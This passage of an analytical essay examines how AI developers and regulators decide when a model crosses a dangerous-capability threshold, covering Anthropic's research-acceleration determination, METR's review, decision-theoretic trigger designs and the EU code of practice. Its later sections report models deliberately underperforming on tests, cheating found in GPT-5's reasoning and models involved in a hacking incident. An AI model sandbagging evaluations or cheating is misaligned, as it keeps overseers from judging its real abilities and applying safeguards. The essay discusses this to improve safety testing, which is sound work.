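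A less noticeable omission is what the index measures. METR's main estimate covers well-specified tasks, and METR was unsure whether open-ended work had sped up as much. It also warned that the benchmarks in Anthropic's index were increasingly saturated. METR found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw "signs of life". Press coverage mostly left out these qualifications. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), based on an Associated Press story, summarised the result as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

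### How "may imminently meet" became "have met"

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public during the same weeks and announced its answer in the sale documents. Zinner compared successive versions of the prospectus with the other statements from that time.

| Date in 2026 | Document | What it stated about the acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Original prospectus | Anthropic might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards |
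| 2 November | First amendment | This had already happened in the past, and Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's review | Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic did not consider that this model had met the threshold, but was uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment | Anthropic had determined that it had met the threshold |

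The last two statements are compatible because the system card is about one model, while Anthropic based its determination on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models." The policy allows this because it covers acceleration that Anthropic either expects or observes.

Anthropic had a good reason to rely on expectations. It explained that much of its evidence comes from "lagging indicators". A benchmark score reflects research that the company finished before it trained the model, so by the time the slope is clearly steeper, research has been moving faster for months. In the first amendment, Anthropic admits that this delay had caught it unprepared before.

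The threshold was originally assessed by testing existing models, but it came to depend on an expert forecast by the company. Forecasts have the worst record of any kind of expert judgment over these years, although most erred by predicting too little progress. If Anthropic's forecasters made the same mistake, the determination came late. Outsiders can't check the forecast, because the prospectus does not specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when. METR saw some of the forecasts but could not publish them.

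OpenAI lacked proof that ChatGPT agent was dangerous but treated it as if it were. In August, Anthropic lacked proof that its research had doubled in speed and reported that it had not. Both companies were honest about their uncertainty, but only OpenAI treated it as a reason for assuming that a threshold had been crossed. Anthropic moved closer to OpenAI's approach with its November determination.

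The immediate consequences were modest, in effect obliging Anthropic to watch its research more closely but not to slow it down. Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" and promised further reports. Its plans for this stage include recording critical AI development work, using AI to watch for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems, and testing its models' alignment more systematically. The policy also recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" them alone.

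### Who decides, and what they have at stake

OpenAI rates its own models, and Anthropic decides whether it has met its own threshold. Both companies have reasons to declare a crossing and reasons not to. Declaring one means heavier security, refused requests from legitimate biologists, and pressure from governments. It also lets the company show customers and investors that it has very capable technology.

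Anthropic's incentives were unusually mixed in November 2026. It filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 17 November, as it prepared to sell shares as soon as practicable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus as putting AI that improves AI at the core of the business plan and warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. Investors could therefore see meeting the threshold as good news. However, they can sue a company that hides a known risk, which may explain why the prospectus disclosed more than the August report. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called on the industry to slow down, citing this same acceleration, and the determination supports his case.

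These motives conflict, so they don't help much in judging whether Anthropic was too quick or too slow to announce a crossing. Its interest in the redactions is clearer. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the company's responsible scaling officer, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive.

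METR took no money from Anthropic but had free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. However, METR can only do this kind of work if companies give it access, and it disclosed that criticising redactions might affect its future access. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Midway through the work, Anthropic withdrew a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion.

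Anthropic's main internal check is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's public mission. Since April 2026 it has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it approves the reviewers. But Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust.

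## Which evidence should trigger a threshold, given the cost of each error

A company that isn't sure whether its model has a dangerous skill can make two mistakes. If it adds safeguards against a skill the model lacks, it wastes money and turns away legitimate users. If it leaves them off and the model has the skill, somebody may use the model to do serious harm. Waiting for better evidence makes the first mistake less likely, but if the model does have the skill, waiting also gives people more time to misuse it.

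*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a government-commissioned review by over 100 experts, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers can act before the evidence is complete, or wait for evidence that often comes only after many people have adopted a technology (One Giant Leap, *The AI evidence dilemma*). They can decide which to do by estimating how much harm would come from acting too early and from waiting too long.

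### When to act

Let p be the probability that the model has the skill, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Adding safeguards wastes (1 − p)F on average, and leaving them off costs pM. So the company should add them when pM is larger than (1 − p)F, which is the same as

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the company should act once the probability that the skill is present reaches 10%. If a miss is 99 times as harmful, the company should act at 1%. It should wait until the skill is more likely present than absent only if the two mistakes are equally harmful.

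This partly explains the dispute over whether Anthropic had crossed its research threshold by July. METR could call a crossing plausible while most of the researchers involved doubted it, because both views are consistent with a probability of, say, 30%. At that probability, a company should act if a miss would be more than about 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm, regardless of whether most of its researchers think the threshold has been crossed.

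M includes only the harm the safeguards would prevent, weighted by its probability. If the safeguards would prevent half of the harm instead of all of it, M halves and the 10% trigger rises to 18%. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) observe that companies mostly considered whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and neglected how likely that was. They warn that this can make thresholds too strict, since malicious people may have no access to the model or society may have built up its defences.

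F differs between safeguards, so a company can use several triggers for the same skill. Keeping better logs is cheap and may be worthwhile at a probability of 1%, while halting development may not be worthwhile until the probability is much higher. Other industries also use more than one threshold. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between two such limits, a common rule is that operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

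Koessler and colleagues would prefer regulators to set the acceptable level of risk, because the public bears much of the harm. Suppose a miss does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, but the company bears all the harm from a false alarm and only a tenth of the harm from a miss. If it counts only the harm it bears, then under the formula it should wait until the probability reaches 53%.

### Combining a benchmark with a panel

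In an example with invented numbers, a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model has the skill. It runs a benchmark that models with the skill pass 90% of the time and models without it pass 30% of the time. The new model passes. The company then asks a panel of experts, who say "not yet". This panel says "not yet" 90% of the time when the skill is absent, but also 50% of the time when it is present.

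The easiest way to combine the evidence is with odds, the probability that the skill is present divided by the probability that it is absent. Each result multiplies the odds by how many times more likely that result is with the skill than without it.

| Stage | Multiply the odds by | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | | 0.25 | 20% |
| The model passes the benchmark | 0.9 / 0.3 = 3 | 0.75 | 43% |
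| The panel says "not yet" | 0.5 / 0.9 ≈ 0.56 | 0.42 | 29% |

If a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, a 29% probability that the AI has the skill exceeds the 10% trigger, so the company should add the safeguards even though the experts disagreed with the benchmark. Their verdict is weak evidence because they often say "not yet" when the skill is there. It would bring the probability below 10% only if they made that mistake no more than about 13% of the time.

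The initial probability of 20% was also above the trigger, so the company should have had safeguards in place before testing. It could then use the tests only to decide whether to remove them. If the model had failed the benchmark, the probability would have fallen to 3%, which would have been a good reason to remove the safeguards.

Multiplying the odds like this assumes that the panel's errors are independent of the benchmark's. They often aren't, for example because the panel has seen the score or its members wrote the questions. If the experts only repeat what the benchmark showed, their verdict shouldn't change the probability.

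Real values for these percentages are hard to get. To learn how often a benchmark is wrong, researchers would need to run it on many models whose skill they had established another way, and trials that could do this, like the one with laboratory novices, are rare and slow. The initial 20% could come from a trend line or a survey of forecasters, but either may be too low, as most recent forecasts of AI progress have been.

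### What a slow answer costs

Kinniment and colleagues put the current doubling time of AI time horizons at about 3.6 months. If experts spend three months reviewing a system, the growth in time horizons by the time they finish is

2^(3/3.6) ≈ 1.8

The panel may be right about the system it reviewed, but by then the best systems can complete tasks about 1.8 times as long. With the older seven-month doubling time, the factor would be about 1.3.

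The delay matters more if the company waits for the review before it starts building safeguards. Suppose a developer needs a year to secure models with a 167-hour horizon, and so has to start when models reach about 17 hours. If a three-month review has to come first, the developer would have to begin it when models reach about 9 hours.

*The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* (foxphilip) advises policymakers to watch the slope of METR's graph more than the current point on it. This is sensible advice about when to start preparing. But a capability threshold is a level, so somebody eventually has to decide whether a particular model has reached it.

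Reviews can be much faster than three months. METR (2026) had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for ten business days before its release. Time horizons would have grown by about 9% in that period. METR called the assessment preliminary. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee, and Anthropic could edit the text before METR signed off on it. The review was therefore faster partly because it was less independent.

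A company can also stop using the model while it waits. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes a promise that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models. He considers this absurdly inadequate. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Fourteen days is enough for a review as brief as METR's, and 90 days would be enough for the three-month panel. Either wait limits the damage from a slow answer about one model, but neither stops competitors from training the next one.

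### Three ways to build a trigger

According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, most company policies use test results to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. The strictest method is an automatic trigger, in which a score above a set number brings in the safeguards without further debate. The best argument for it is that companies find reasons to excuse a result once they know it, a point Koessler and colleagues make in favour of fixing the acceptable level of risk in advance. An automatic trigger is also fast, and outsiders can check whether the company obeyed it.

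The argument against the first design is that benchmarks may lack construct validity. The International AI Safety Report, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, warns that "benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict real-world utility or risk". The second design leaves the decision to an expert panel, which can allow for this weakness, discard broken questions and consider evidence that nobody planned to collect.

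A third design uses the benchmark to shift the burden of proof. If a model passes, the company applies the safeguards and keeps them until experts rule out the skill. A quick, cheap test does the screening, and the experts judge a system that already exists, which they do much better than forecasting. Because the safeguards stay in force during the review, a slow review costs the company money rather than exposing the public to risk.

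How well this works depends on what counts as ruling the skill out. The table below uses the invented numbers from the earlier example, with a loss of 1 for a false alarm and 9 for a miss. The fourth row assumes a more thorough panel, which rules the skill out in half the cases where it is absent and 5% of those where it is present.

| Design | False alarms, if the skill is absent | Misses, if it is present | Average cost |
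|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark as automatic trigger | 30% | 10% | 0.42 |
| Ordinary panel alone | 10% | 50% | 0.98 |
| Alarm that an ordinary "not yet" cancels | 3% | 55% | 1.01 |
| Alarm that only a thorough panel can cancel | 15% | 14.5% | 0.38 |
| Safeguards always on | 100% | 0% | 0.80 |

An alarm that an ordinary panel can cancel is the worst design in the table, worse even than asking the panel alone, because the safeguards stay on only if both the benchmark and the panel detect the skill. With a thorough panel, the same design is the best in the table, but it is only slightly better than the automatic trigger, and it loses that advantage if the experts wrongly rule the skill out more than about 7% of the time. The table also leaves out the cost of the review. Experts should therefore need strong evidence to cancel the alarm, and a company that can't assemble a panel good enough to provide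 it would do better with the automatic trigger.

Google already uses an early warning threshold. Tech Policy Press quotes one of Google's model cards, in a passage on cyberattacks, as saying that the model "has passed our early warning alert threshold". But an early warning shifts the burden of proof only if the company must then add safeguards until somebody shows that they are unnecessary.

### What the European code requires

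The most detailed official guidance is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code is voluntary, but developers of the most advanced models can follow it to comply with the AI Act, which the Commission has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Companies that sign the code run light, possibly automated tests at trigger points chosen in advance, such as a date or an amount of training compute. Worrying results lead to a deeper assessment, and reports of serious incidents can too. For the main risks, companies also define measurable levels of capability, including at least one their model hasn't reached, and estimate when they will have a model that reaches the next one. They may proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable. This resembles the alarm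 design, especially because the company has to justify going ahead.

Under the code, the determination must include a safety margin, which should allow for, among other things, improvements in the model after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out its full ability, and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". Judging by the record since 2022, that last item should make the margin for forecasts considerably larger. The code's recitals also include trend extrapolation in identifying risks where the scientific data are too poor for a complete assessment.

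However, the code gives no value for F/(F + M). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies set their own acceptable level of risk, although fixing it in advance stops them from loosening their standards just before a release. A company could therefore follow the procedure and still act only at 50% when the public would want it to act at 10%.

Company policies needed a lot of improvement before the code took full effect. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%.

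### Gaming, saturation and hidden ability

If training for the benchmark raised the pass rate of models without the skill from 30% to 60%, a pass in the example would raise the probability that the model has the skill to only 27%, instead of 43%. But a company that wants to avoid safeguards has an incentive to get a low score. It can use weak prompts, allow few attempts or leave out useful tools, and then report that the model failed.

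An automatic trigger is very vulnerable to this, and so is an alarm, because the experts never see a failed test. To address this, the code requires companies to use the best available methods for bringing out a model's abilities, such as extra computing time, better tools and fine-tuning, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Letting outsiders run the test would also help.

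A saturated benchmark causes false alarms rather than misses. Once every new model passes, an automatic trigger requires safeguards for all of them. That is safe but expensive, and companies will be tempted to drop the test. Under the alarm design, every model goes to the experts, so the benchmark no longer saves them any work. A panel on its own doesn't depend on a pass mark, but it may also run out of tasks hard enough to be informative.

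Deliberate underperformance by the model is harder to handle. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for the report, warns that models can change their behaviour depending on context, which complicates safety testing. In the example, failing the benchmark lowered the probability that the model had the skill to 3%. If a model with the skill had a one-in-four chance of deliberately failing, that probability would be just over 10% after a failure, and the company could no longer use the test to justify removing its safeguards.

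Adding a panel may not help much, since a model that hides its ability on the benchmark can also hide it from the experts. Evidence that doesn't depend on the model's cooperation is more useful. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how an automated review of GPT-5's written reasoning found many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. The code provides for outside evaluators to see such reasoning where it exists and to test the version with the fewest safety restrictions. A company can also use training compute as a trigger, since the model can't disguise it. Koessler and colleagues consider compute too crude for deciding what safeguards a model needs but suitable for deciding which models to examine more closely.

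### Conflicts of interest and split panels

All three designs let a company protect its interests in some way, whether by choosing an easy pass mark, appointing sympathetic experts or withholding evidence from them. Koessler and colleagues suggest one remedy, which is to split a risk into steps and give each to a different assessor. For a biological attack, one assessor might estimate how much AI helps people obtain a pathogen, and another how much it helps them release it. An assessor who skews an estimate then can't be sure how it will affect the total.

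The code requires independent outside evaluators. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) notes exceptions for models comparable to ones already shown to be safe and for companies that can't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. One way to comply with the code's rules on responsibility is to put risk assessment under an executive who doesn't also run research or products. Companies must also give the EU's AI Office their safety reports without commercial redactions.

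The burden of proof matters most when evidence is redacted. METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic had it remove was open to several plausible interpretations. If outsiders have to prove that a skill is present, a company gains by withholding ambiguous evidence. But if the company has to prove that the skill is absent, withholding evidence weakens its case, and a reviewer only has to find that case unconvincing, as METR did with Anthropic's February report.

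Experts with no stake in the answer may still disagree. Suppose eight members of a panel put the probability of a dangerous skill at 2% and the other two put it at 60%. A majority vote would go eight to two against adding safeguards, but the average probability is 13.6%, which is above a 10% trigger. A majority vote in effect applies a 50% standard, however harmful a miss would be. Giving each member a veto has the opposite fault, because one stubborn expert could keep the safeguards on for years. A better method would be to ask every member for a probability, average the answers and publish the spread.

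An automatic trigger avoids such disputes until something happens that the test didn't cover. In July 2026, several AI safety experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI models involved in a hacking incident during a cybersecurity test appeared to have reached the company's Critical level. OpenAI had pledged to pause development at that level until it had better controls. The experts could compare the incident with the published definition, but the decision was up to OpenAI's leaders.

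MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025) makes the more basic objection that any list of warning signs will be incomplete, possibly in ways that prove fatal. No choice of trigger can fix this, because neither a benchmark nor a panel will test for a danger that nobody has thought of. The code's requirement for open-ended testing helps a little, as does treating a serious incident as a trigger in itself, although some of the harm may already have happened by then.
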